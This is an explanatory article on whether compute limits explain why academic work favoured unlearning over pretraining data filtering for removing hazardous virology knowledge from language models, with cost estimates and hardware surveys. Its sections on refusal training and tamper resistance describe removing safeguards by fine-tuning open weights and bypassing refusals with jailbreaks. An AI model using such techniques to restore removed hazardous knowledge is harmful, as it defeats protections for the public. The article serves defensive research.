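# Academic compute limits and the preference for unlearning over pretraining data filtering

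## Unlearning, data filtering and the claim that compute decided between them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of writing. Some of that writing contains knowledge that could help somebody do serious harm, such as the parts of virology that bear on biological weapons. There are two broad ways to produce a model without that knowledge. Developers can remove the relevant text before the model learns from it (pretraining data filtering), or researchers can alter the finished model so that it loses the knowledge, or appears to (post-hoc unlearning).

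Before 2025, far more published work addressed unlearning than data filtering. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers on unlearning published since 2021, while open experiments on filtering out dangerous knowledge were rare. One explanation is that altering a released model costs little, while training a new one costs more than universities could afford.

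### How a model is made and where each method acts

Developers first collect and clean text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, software splits this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model guess each next token. After every batch of guesses, it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the next guesses slightly better. The model gains most of its knowledge, including what it knows about virology, during this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

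After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on much less data to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. A saved copy of the model's weights is called a checkpoint. Some companies keep their checkpoints private and let users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish a checkpoint for download as an open-weight model, which anyone can run, study and change. A university group can therefore start its research from a pretraining run that somebody else has paid for.

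Suppose a developer wants a model that can tutor a biology student but lacks certain virology knowledge, such as the laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses. Filtering aims to remove documents containing that knowledge before pretraining starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. The first stage flags documents using a list of telltale terms, and the second uses a small classifier, trained on papers labelled by experts, to select which flagged documents to drop. The model then trains on what is left.

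Unlearning starts from the finished checkpoint, already trained on the virology papers along with everything else. The researcher then briefly trains it further to undo what it learned from those papers and leave the rest alone.

Refusal training also works on the finished model, but it does not try to remove knowledge. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it declines such requests in general. The knowledge stays in the weights, as O'Brien pointed out on the forum LessWrong, and anyone with an open-weight copy can fine-tune the refusals away. Even without the weights, a user may find a wording that gets past the refusals, known as a jailbreak.

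### What counts as forgetting

Unlearning and its formal vocabulary come from privacy law, under which a person may demand that a company delete their data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition. It divides the training data, D, into the forget set, F, which is to be deleted, and the retain set, which is everything else. The retrained reference model is a fresh model trained only on the retain set, so it has never seen F. Because training involves chance, the definition compares probability distributions over models rather than single models. Unlearning is exact if the model after unlearning has the same distribution as the retrained one, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions, by some stated measure, stays within a stated tolerance.

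In the virology example, the retrained reference model is trained from scratch on everything except the virology papers. This is a filtered model, provided the filter catches exactly the papers in F. A group that cannot train a filtered model therefore also lacks the standard for judging unlearning. Qiu and colleagues call complete retraining generally infeasible for language models, because of the scale and because outsiders cannot obtain the original data. They settle for the looser goal that the model should no longer hold the content of the forget set and should keep everything else.

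Work on dangerous knowledge loosened the terms again. The forget set became the material a model should lose, and the retain set the material on which it should perform as before. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of biology papers from the PubMed database as its forget set. These papers stand in for a whole field, so nobody needs to show that the model trained on them specifically. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles that doesn't focus on biology. Li and colleagues had also prepared a retain set of ordinary biology but found that their method worked better when the two sets had little in common. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still takes its forget set from the same benchmark and its retain set from Wikitext.

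Yoon and colleagues think this should not be called unlearning. They argue that without a retrained model to compare against, a researcher has shown only that the model stopped giving certain answers, which they call suppression. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) use "unlearning" for both removal and suppression but sort methods by which one they aim for, and they add that many methods built for removal may in practice only suppress knowledge. Most of the literature also uses the word broadly, which leaves doubt about what it covers.

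Researchers mostly test models for dangerous biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. It is part of Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, whose public release has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used all 1,273 biology questions to measure forgetting. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. One sample question asks for a difficulty in producing a genetic system for a large virus, such as the one that causes COVID-19, and a possible solution.

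The name includes "proxy" because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about proxy knowledge, which is less harmful material that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind. There is some evidence that the substitution works. The team had set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they examined scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a middling result may reflect test-taking tricks as much as knowledge of virology. The test also measures only factual knowledge, so a high score does not mean that a model could guide anyone through making a weapon.

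For open-weight models, it also matters whether the removed knowledge can be restored. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a model withstands before that knowledge returns. To measure it, a researcher acts as an attacker, fine-tuning the model on virology papers and pausing at intervals to repeat the test. The result is given in training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) or in tokens of text. A milder attack uses harmless text with no virology in it. If the score recovers anyway, the knowledge was still in the weights, because the new text could not have taught it. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered models resist tampering for much longer than models altered after training. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group that led that work, uses the term "resistance" rather than "robustness" because an attacker with enough good data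 should eventually be able to teach the model what the filter kept out.

### Gradient ascent, RMU and circuit breaking

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of the common methods. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied it to models of up to 2.7 billion weights in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. Ordinary training minimises the loss, −Σ log p(next token | tokens so far), which is small when the model gives the text high probability. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure on the forget set with the sign reversed, so each step makes the virology papers less probable. Jang and colleagues needed only a few such steps per deletion. But the reversed objective has no lower bound, because a probability can always shrink further, and continuing to reduce it can severely damage the model's other abilities. Researchers therefore usually minimise L(forget)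 + λ·L(retain), as Ren and colleagues explain, where L(forget) is the reversed loss, L(retain) penalises damage on the retain set and λ sets how much that damage counts.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, targets the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, rather than its output probabilities. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) gives its objective as ‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖², averaged over the data. Here f is forget text, r is retain text, h gives the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer and h₀ those of the original model. The vector u points in a random direction fixed at the start, and c sets its length. Training pushes the activations for a virology paper towards a meaningless fixed point, while the α term keeps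 the activations for Wikipedia text close to where they were. On forget text, the later layers then receive noise and produce wrong or nonsensical answers. Li and colleagues introduced the method together with the benchmark. One version of their paper calls it CUT and computes the direction by contrasting a prompt that addresses the model as a novice with one that addresses it as an expert. In that version, a model of 7 billion weights fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio and lost only 1.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but it also lost much of its introductory virology, which the biology student in the example would have wanted.

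Circuit breaking is a closely related method that also combines a term for harmful material with a term that holds benign activations in place. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a general defence against harmful output, and O'Brien and colleagues later applied it to virology as a rival to filtering. Instead of pushing activations for harmful material towards a random point, training turns them until they are perpendicular to the original ones. The harmful term penalises cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the penalty ends once the similarity reaches 0. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only small added matrices called adapters. The harmful term's coefficient falls from its full value to half during training, while the benign term's rises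 from zero to the same level. On one 8-billion-weight model, the procedure cut the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across a set of mostly adversarial tests. Those attacks manipulated the model's inputs or activations, but none retrained its weights.

### The compute explanation and its four claims

All three methods need a checkpoint, two modest sets of text and a short training run. An experiment on filtering needs a model pretrained from scratch, and really at least two, since the filtered model means little without an unfiltered twin. Hence the compute explanation ("compute" is the field's word for processing power and the time spent using it), which EleutherAI itself has put forward. It sounds like one statement, but it consists of four:

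1. A filtering experiment costs the researcher far more than an unlearning experiment.
2. Academics could not meet that cost.
3. The cost, and not some other reason, steered their choice of topic.
4. The literature that resulted was misleading in ways one can identify.

The difference in compute between unlearning and filtering can be calculated, usually in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour) or FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). A fair count covers the whole study, including trial runs and repetitions, not only the run reported in the paper. It also has to take into account who is filtering. For a developer who will pretrain a model anyway, filtering adds almost nothing; O'Brien and colleagues put their classifier at under 1% of the training compute. An outsider with no other reason to pretrain has to count the pretraining run as well. Terms like "expensive"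 are little help because they depend on the comparison. *Don't Forget It!* calls RMU "computationally expensive" because it compares RMU with a method that needs even less compute.

Estimating how much compute academics could use requires surveys of university hardware and records of what researchers can borrow, rent or receive as a gift, since a department may have access to far more than it owns. These figures are useful only when compared with the compute a useful experiment needs. A model too small to learn any virology cannot show what filtering virology does. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it answered half of WMDP-Bio correctly and saved the rest of their compute budget for filtering. A group content with an easier subject and a simpler test could have used a much smaller model, and so needed less compute.

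It is harder to establish why researchers chose unlearning. They state reasons in their papers, but they write introductions to justify a study, not to record how they came to it. Better evidence may be what researchers with plenty of hardware chose to publish, and whether filtering studies appeared as computation got cheaper. Other possible explanations also need to be ruled out. People usually invoke privacy law after a model has been trained, when it is too late to filter its pretraining data. A ready-made benchmark with a method to beat encourages further papers, whatever the researchers' budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as potentially expensive, but also as error-prone and slow to give feedback, and the last two problems might deter even a well-funded laboratory.

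A lopsided literature need not mislead anybody. The charge is that there was a selection effect, meaning that the experiments researchers were able or inclined to run distorted what the literature shows. Supporting that charge requires naming a belief that a reader would have taken from the unlearning papers and finding an experiment that contradicts it. Half of the evidence is in the papers, which show what researchers compared their methods with, which tests they used, and how hard they tried to recover the knowledge. The other half has to come from experiments in which the same team trains filtered and unfiltered models under otherwise equal conditions and compares them with the unlearning methods.

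## What an unlearning experiment and a filtering experiment cost

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Microsoft researchers Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, forget the Harry Potter novels. Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model. Eldan and Russinovich reported that about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning stopped it from recalling the novels, with almost no loss on common benchmarks.

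They trained the model to continue passages from the books as if it had never read them. Before fine-tuning, the model gave "magic" a 22% chance of following "Harry Potter studies". After 120 steps, the chance was practically zero. Elsewhere they report that the run took half an hour on four A100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), which is two GPU-hours rather than one. To prepare the training text, they also trained another copy of the model further on the books and had GPT-4 suggest generic replacements for about 1,500 expressions. Even if all this took ten GPU-hours, pretraining would still have taken about 18,000 times as many.

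### What unlearning runs on

More recent unlearning experiments still fit on one server. For *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) used between two L40 GPUs (48 gigabytes of memory each) and eight H200s (141 gigabytes each). They note that most earlier studies used models the size of Llama 2 7B, a size they call "feasible for most academic labs".

Suriyakumar and colleagues were limited by memory. Fine-tuning a model requires enough GPU memory to hold its weights, a gradient for each weight, and the optimizer state. The established unlearning methods needed at least two A100s for a model with 13 billion weights, and ran out of memory on eight H200s for one with 70 billion. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead left the large model's weights unchanged and used two smaller models to correct its predictions. Their method needed four H200s.

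Running times are harder to find than lists of hardware, but token counts give a fair estimate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran RMU for 1,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 8 million tokens, well past the point where further training made much difference. O'Brien and colleagues report 34 GPU-hours for fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens. At that speed, the RMU run would take about an hour on one GPU, much like the Harry Potter run.

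Some methods need much more compute. TAR, for example, trains a model against simulated tampering. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because it required too much compute, even though they were pretraining their own models.

### One pretraining run, step by step

The appendices to *Deep Ignorance* contain enough detail to work out what a filtering experiment costs. The usual estimate for the computation in a training run is

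C = 6PD

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. When the model guesses the next token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the guesses cost 2PD operations over the whole run. Working backwards from the errors to adjust the weights costs about twice as much, 4PD, because the software has to compute corrections both for the activations and for the weights.

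O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32PD on their own runs. Most of the excess over 6PD comes from activation checkpointing, which is unrelated to saving checkpoints of a model. The backward calculation needs the activations from the forward one, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so the software kept only some and recomputed the rest when needed. Doing this throughout the network amounts to a second forward calculation, which adds 2PD and brings the total to 8PD. Smaller overheads make up the remaining 0.32PD.

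With 6.86 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, one model required

C = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs.

The team trained on H100s, which averaged 558 trillion operations per second each, or 56% of Nvidia's stated maximum. Dividing the total number of operations by that speed gives 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on the team's 128 GPUs. The team used less than a tenth of the GPU-hours that Meta used to train Llama 2 7B, because H100s are faster than Meta's A100s and the team stopped training early.

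### The same run on a university machine

Suppose a university group has one server with eight H100s and gets the same speed from each. Training one model would occupy the server for 81 days. Training a filtered model and an unfiltered one for comparison would take 163 days, more than five months, during which nobody else could use the machine. If the group then found a fault in its filter, retraining the filtered model would take another 81 days.

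The group could rent processors instead. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The pair needs 31,264 GPU-hours, which would cost about $86,000 at the price customers were paying and $110,000 at the advertised price.

The fine-tuning attacks in the same paper make a good comparison because an attack, like unlearning, is a short training run on a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues report a time of about 17 hours on two H200s. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists one vendor's price for an H200 as $3.62 an hour, so 17 hours on two would cost $123. The team ran four attacks on each model, and if each took 17 hours, the set cost about $490. The cost of the two pretrained models would cover about 700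 runs at $123 each.

A whole study needs more than a pair of training runs. The team released checkpoints from four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens, one on unfiltered text and three on text filtered to different degrees. It then ran eight versions of a final stage called annealing, each starting from one of these four runs and training on another 50 billion tokens of selected text. Eight complete runs would have taken about 125,000 GPU-hours, but sharing the pretraining reduced the total to about 68,000.

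At the October 2026 price, those 68,000 hours would cost about $187,000, but the team's contract for all its pretraining came to $476,000. Abandoned runs, idle time on reserved machines and a higher price per hour could explain the difference. The contract also excludes the development of the filters, which the team did on donated processors, and the attacks, which it ran on Isambard, a British research cluster.

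| Experiment | Processor time | Rental cost at October 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Harry Potter (fine-tuning only) | 1–2 A100-hours | under $6, even at the H100 price |
| Fine-tuning attack on a 6.9-billion-weight model | 34 H200-hours | $123 |
| Pretraining one such model | 15,632 H100-hours | $43,000 |
| Pretraining a filtered and an unfiltered model | 31,264 H100-hours | $86,000 |
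| Pretraining behind all the released *Deep Ignorance* models | about 68,000 H100-hours | $187,000 |

### Who pays for the pretraining

Hardly any of this money goes on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most thorough filter used 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. A version that used the classifier only on the annealing text took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went on generating extra training examples for the classifier, while running the finished filter over the text took about 0.25% of the training computation. The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights.

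The percentage understates the GPU time that filtering took by a little. The team's filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU time needed to train a model. At full speed, the GPUs would have finished the classifier's arithmetic in only about 40 GPU-hours, so they must have been idle or running slowly most of the time, perhaps while CPUs did the keyword search, which the FLOP count leaves out. Renting the GPUs for the whole run would cost about $7,900, although one pass over the text could serve several models.

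The labels cost money too. They came from the datasets of the WMDP benchmark, which Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 to make. A developer who wanted to filter out another subject might have to pay for similar work, and so might a researcher who wanted to unlearn it, because unlearning needs a forget set.

A developer who is going to pretrain anyway might save a few thousand dollars by choosing unlearning over filtering, but both cost so little compared with pretraining that compute is little reason to prefer either. A researcher with no other use for the models has to run the filter and pretrain two models, which together take about 240 times as much computation as the filter alone.

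Unlearning likewise appears to need little compute because someone else has already pretrained the model. Eldan and Russinovich's experiment took 1 GPU-hour, but it started from Llama 2 7B, which Meta had spent 184,000 GPU-hours pretraining and then released for free.

A free checkpoint also lets a researcher afford trial and error. Most unlearning methods have several settings that need tuning, such as the length of the random vector in RMU and the weight on the retain term. Trying every combination of five values for each of three settings, with three random seeds (different starting points for the chance elements of training) per combination, would take 375 runs. At two GPU-hours each, they would take 750 GPU-hours and cost about $2,100 at the H100 price, less than 5% of the cost of pretraining one model. The same search over pretraining runs would cost about $16 million.

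O'Brien and colleagues say that they did almost no tuning of their training settings, and they released one model for each combination of filters. Rathi and Radford note that they used a single random seed for one of their comparisons. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who worked from released checkpoints, could average their results over three seeds. With one run per filter, it is hard to tell a small effect of the filter from chance, though a large effect would still stand out.

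The cost of pretraining also limits what unlearning researchers can check. Suriyakumar and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark with one task on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books. For each task, they wanted a clean model, one not trained on the forget set. Llama 2 was already clean for the news task because the articles appeared after Meta had collected its training data. They left out the books task because there was no Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, and making one would have meant pretraining from scratch.

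However, other researchers can start from a filtered model too, once somebody has paid to train it and released it. The *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints include models saved just before annealing. Repeating only the annealing stage with a different filter would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, which is a little over a week on eight H100s, or about $3,900 in rent. A group that did this would have to keep the original pretraining filter, so it could test only part of what filtering does.

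### Why a smaller model may not do

The obvious way to save money is to train a smaller model, which also needs fewer tokens. Rathi and Radford trained their models on roughly 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. At a fixed ratio, computation grows with the square of the number of weights, so a model a tenth of the size costs a hundredth as much. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights and, by the 6PD formula, took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to train, around an eightieth of a *Deep Ignorance* run. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues achieved, that would take about 200 GPU-hours, or a day on eight H100s, and cost about $540.

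But a model this small may know too little virology for filtering to make a visible difference. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 28% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores about 25%. Removing everything it knows about the subject could then lower its score by only about three points. With 1,273 questions, the difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance alone, so even a perfect filter's effect could be hard to distinguish from noise.

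O'Brien and colleagues planned for this problem. They trained until the unfiltered model passed 50%, and they chose the annealing text partly to raise its score, using more scientific papers than a comparable open model had. The unfiltered model reached 52.8%, but its score fell to 43.2% without the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It scored 36.3% in a stricter format, which gives no list of choices and requires the model to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Even a $43,000 run therefore left the unfiltered model only 11 points above random guessing on the hardest version of the test.

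Rathi and Radford fell short of the same threshold. They wrote that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medicine instead. Their models below 1.8 billion weights were still too weak for the medical benchmarks to show whether filtering helped. The 1.8-billion-weight models also did badly when trained on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to a collection of educational pages. For the smaller models, they measured how well each one predicted medical text. This measure can detect differences long before a model can pass an exam, but it is less direct evidence of what the model could tell a user.

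The threshold for virology is uncertain and doesn't depend on model size alone. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has little more than half as many weights as their own model, and it scored 61% on WMDP-Bio. They attribute other developers' better results mainly to much more training data. A researcher could therefore pass the threshold with a smaller model by training it for longer, but the extra tokens would use up much of the compute saved.

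A filtering experiment can cost about $1,100 for a pair of models or about $86,000, depending on what the researcher wants to learn. The $86,000 experiment is the only example that tests for dangerous biological knowledge with the questions used in the unlearning literature.

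## What surveys say about the hardware academics have

Whether a university group could spare a server for five months to train a *Deep Ignorance* pair depends on how many GPUs its members can use and for how long. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academic AI researchers about both for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). They shared the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students.

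### Four GPUs for a few days

The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days on one experiment. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore define "academic hardware" as one to eight GPUs for days or, at the higher end, weeks. The GPUs were mostly A100s and two cheaper Nvidia models, the RTX 3090 and the A6000. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s.

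Few respondents could get around these limits by renting hardware, as 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Universities had a good reason to buy instead, because a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But 41% of respondents said their cluster could not run a single job across several servers, so they could only do training runs that fit on one machine.

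Between 70% and 80% of respondents used GPUs for fine-tuning, for running finished models and for training small ones. Only 17% reported pretraining experiments, on models with fewer than 1 billion weights. An unlearning experiment takes a few hours on one server, so it fits easily into the work these researchers already do.

With 50 answers, 17% is eight or nine people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This sample was not random, and people who were annoyed with their cluster may have been more likely to respond. Khandelwal and colleagues asked which GPUs people could use at their "university's compute cluster", so the answers probably leave out time on national supercomputers or a company collaborator's machines. The researchers also did not ask why people worked on their topics.

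*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports an older and larger survey, which found that access to GPUs was uneven. It received 312 responses from language-processing researchers in July 2021, about a quarter of them from industry. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 87.8% had 9.7% of the total between them, or about five each. Fifteen people had 85.6%, and one of them had access to about 3,000 GPUs, more than a quarter of all those reported. The exact shares therefore depend heavily on who answered, and Lee and colleagues warn that their sample is not representative.

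More than half of the respondents to Lee and colleagues' survey (57.4%) had been unable in the previous year to run an experiment important to one of their projects. Yet the survey found no significant difference in GPU access between academia and industry. A few people with enormous resources accounted for most of the gap, and most people in both sectors had little.

More recent figures mostly measure what researchers used, which may be less than what they had. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on large, general-purpose models. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs. Late in 2024 they also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers (these numbers match those in Lee and colleagues' survey by coincidence). For 140 of these papers, they could compare the published GPU count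 with the author's own, and 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2025 with 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median paper's hardware was far more powerful in 2025 than in 2020, but it was still equivalent to only four A100s. The April 2024 survey is still the usual reference for what hardware academics have access to. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), for example, cited its figures in November 2026.

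### How long pretraining takes on academic hardware

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train models on these machines. They used Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They timed a few training steps for each model on each set of GPUs, then scaled that time up to the full number of steps.

To find the fastest setup, they tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques. One such technique, sharding, divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs instead of copying them to each one. They excluded any shortcut that would change how the model learns, so the training recipe stayed the same as EleutherAI's. The table gives the shortest training times they found, in days per model.

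| Pythia model | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 160 million weights | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million weights | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion weights | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion weights | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion weights | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B on 64 GPUs for three days, which is 192 GPU-days. With the right settings, four A100s can do the same work in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. With default settings, they would need 41 days. The two largest models would not run with default settings, even on eight H100s.

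Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that academics can pretrain more than people commonly assume. They think research groups often avoid controlled pretraining experiments, partly because hardly anyone knows what such experiments would require on university hardware. They give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective contributed less than they had thought. Comparing a model pretrained on filtered data with one pretrained on unfiltered data is also a controlled pretraining experiment.

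The timings support the claim that some groups could pretrain, but there is less evidence that academics overestimated the difficulty. The survey did not ask respondents how long they thought pretraining would take. Anyone who had tried Pythia-1B with default settings would have been right to expect 41 days, and anyone who relied on the manufacturers' stated speeds would have underestimated the time by a factor of about six. Many groups may have lacked engineering knowledge as well as hardware.

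The benchmark probably also underestimates training times a little, since it used random data and left out some of the overhead of a real run. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured for *Deep Ignorance*, training a 6.9-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens with eight H100s would take about 44 days, compared with 32 days in the table.

### Whether compute steers the choice of topic

The idea of a "compute divide" goes back at least to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020). Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence since deep learning took off in 2012. They attributed the widening gap between those firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power.

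Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) looked at topics more directly in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counting words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers published from 2012 to 2021 across 25 subfields. When these words became 10% more common in a subfield, the share of papers written entirely by academics fell by 1.73%. In language modelling it fell by 2.76%. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

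Over the same period, academics increasingly studied models that companies gave away. The number of papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Besiroglu and colleagues expected more such research because most academic labs could not develop large models themselves. Unlearning fits this pattern because researchers can apply it to a model that has already been released.

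But a falling academic share doesn't show that any academic changed topic, since companies may just have published more in the subfields that mattered to their products. More GPUs also wouldn't solve two problems that Besiroglu and colleagues mention: universities lack engineers to run large clusters, and academics may see little novelty in improving a well-explored method.

Hao and colleagues' data are mixed evidence that compute limits what researchers study. Only 13.3% of the papers in their sample were mainly about pretraining, and these used significantly more GPUs than papers about later stages, as one would expect if compute were a constraint. However, the number of GPUs did not differ significantly between academic and industrial papers. Most industry authors also published experiments that needed only a few GPUs, and a shortage of hardware is unlikely to be the only reason.

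The typical paper may be a poor guide to whether academics can pretrain models, though, because pretraining depends on rare, large allocations of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry-affiliated groups at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups', and that about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic ones. Chen and colleagues likewise found more papers with industry authors among the fifth of papers that used the most compute.

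Peer review may have added to the pressure. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 30.1% of respondents said reviewers had asked for experiments they could not afford. An academic who filtered the data for a very small model could reasonably expect a reviewer to ask for a bigger one. The Conference on Language Modeling, which began in 2024, tries to prevent this by reminding reviewers that most researchers lack large-scale compute.

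### Public machines and donated time

By 2026, academics could apply for much more compute than their own universities owned. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a GPU closely related to the H100. According to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, nobody in the country could train a large language model from scratch before Isambard-AI opened. After a year, it had almost 4,000 users, and every call for applications had been oversubscribed.

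The compute a group gets there depends on the type of grant. The basic grant provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the national research funder. By Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, training Pythia-1B takes about 770 H100-hours and training Pythia-6.9B takes about 6,100. The basic grant could therefore cover six pairs of 1B models, each pair with one model trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, but only a single 6.9B model, with no second model for comparison.

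Larger grants would cover the comparison. Another UKRI call offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. The upper figure is about twice what it took to pretrain all the released *Deep Ignorance* models. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists another route offering up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, but applicants must work in priority areas for science. The areas it names include nuclear fusion and medical research, but not AI safety.

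Some groups have used the machine for this kind of controlled experiment. The UK AI Security Institute ran two projects there on how training data affects a model, including one with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on deliberately corrupted data. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a university project that used 50,000 GPU-hours to train more than 600 small financial forecasting models.

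The United States started a pilot of its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2024, combining government machines with contributions from companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the programme, and its *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 28 private-sector contributors. By September 2026 the pilot had more than 800 projects, and NSF was turning it into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run NAIRR's operations centre.

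These totals don't show how many teams received enough time to pretrain a language model. The five projects that NSF highlighted included pest identification, cancer treatment planning and a test of whether AI can untie knots, but none concerned language models' pretraining data. Access is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

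Switzerland has gone furthest for its size in providing compute to academics. A respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned a planned national cluster for Swiss universities, and the researchers confirmed that it would have 10,000 H100s. The whole cluster could pretrain a *Deep Ignorance* pair in about three hours if the job ran as efficiently at that scale.

Most of this capacity arrived too late to affect research published before 2025, and it may not reach everyone who needs it. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the common view that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will solve the problem on their own.

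### Filtering at 1 billion and at 7 billion weights

Training a filtered and an unfiltered Pythia with 1 billion weights each would take 36 days on four A100s. Survey respondents who could keep four GPUs for weeks could have done this, but the typical respondent had them only for days. The typical respondent could have run the experiment with fewer training tokens. Pythia-1B was trained on 300 tokens per weight, while Rathi and Radford used about 20 in their filtering experiments. At their ratio, training both models would take between two and three days.

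Academics could therefore have studied filtering at this size before 2025, on a subject easier to learn than virology. Longer training might have let them study virology too. Khandelwal and colleagues note that OLMo-1B, a newer open model of similar size, trained on ten times as many tokens as Pythia-1B. But training each model on that many tokens would take about six months on four A100s.

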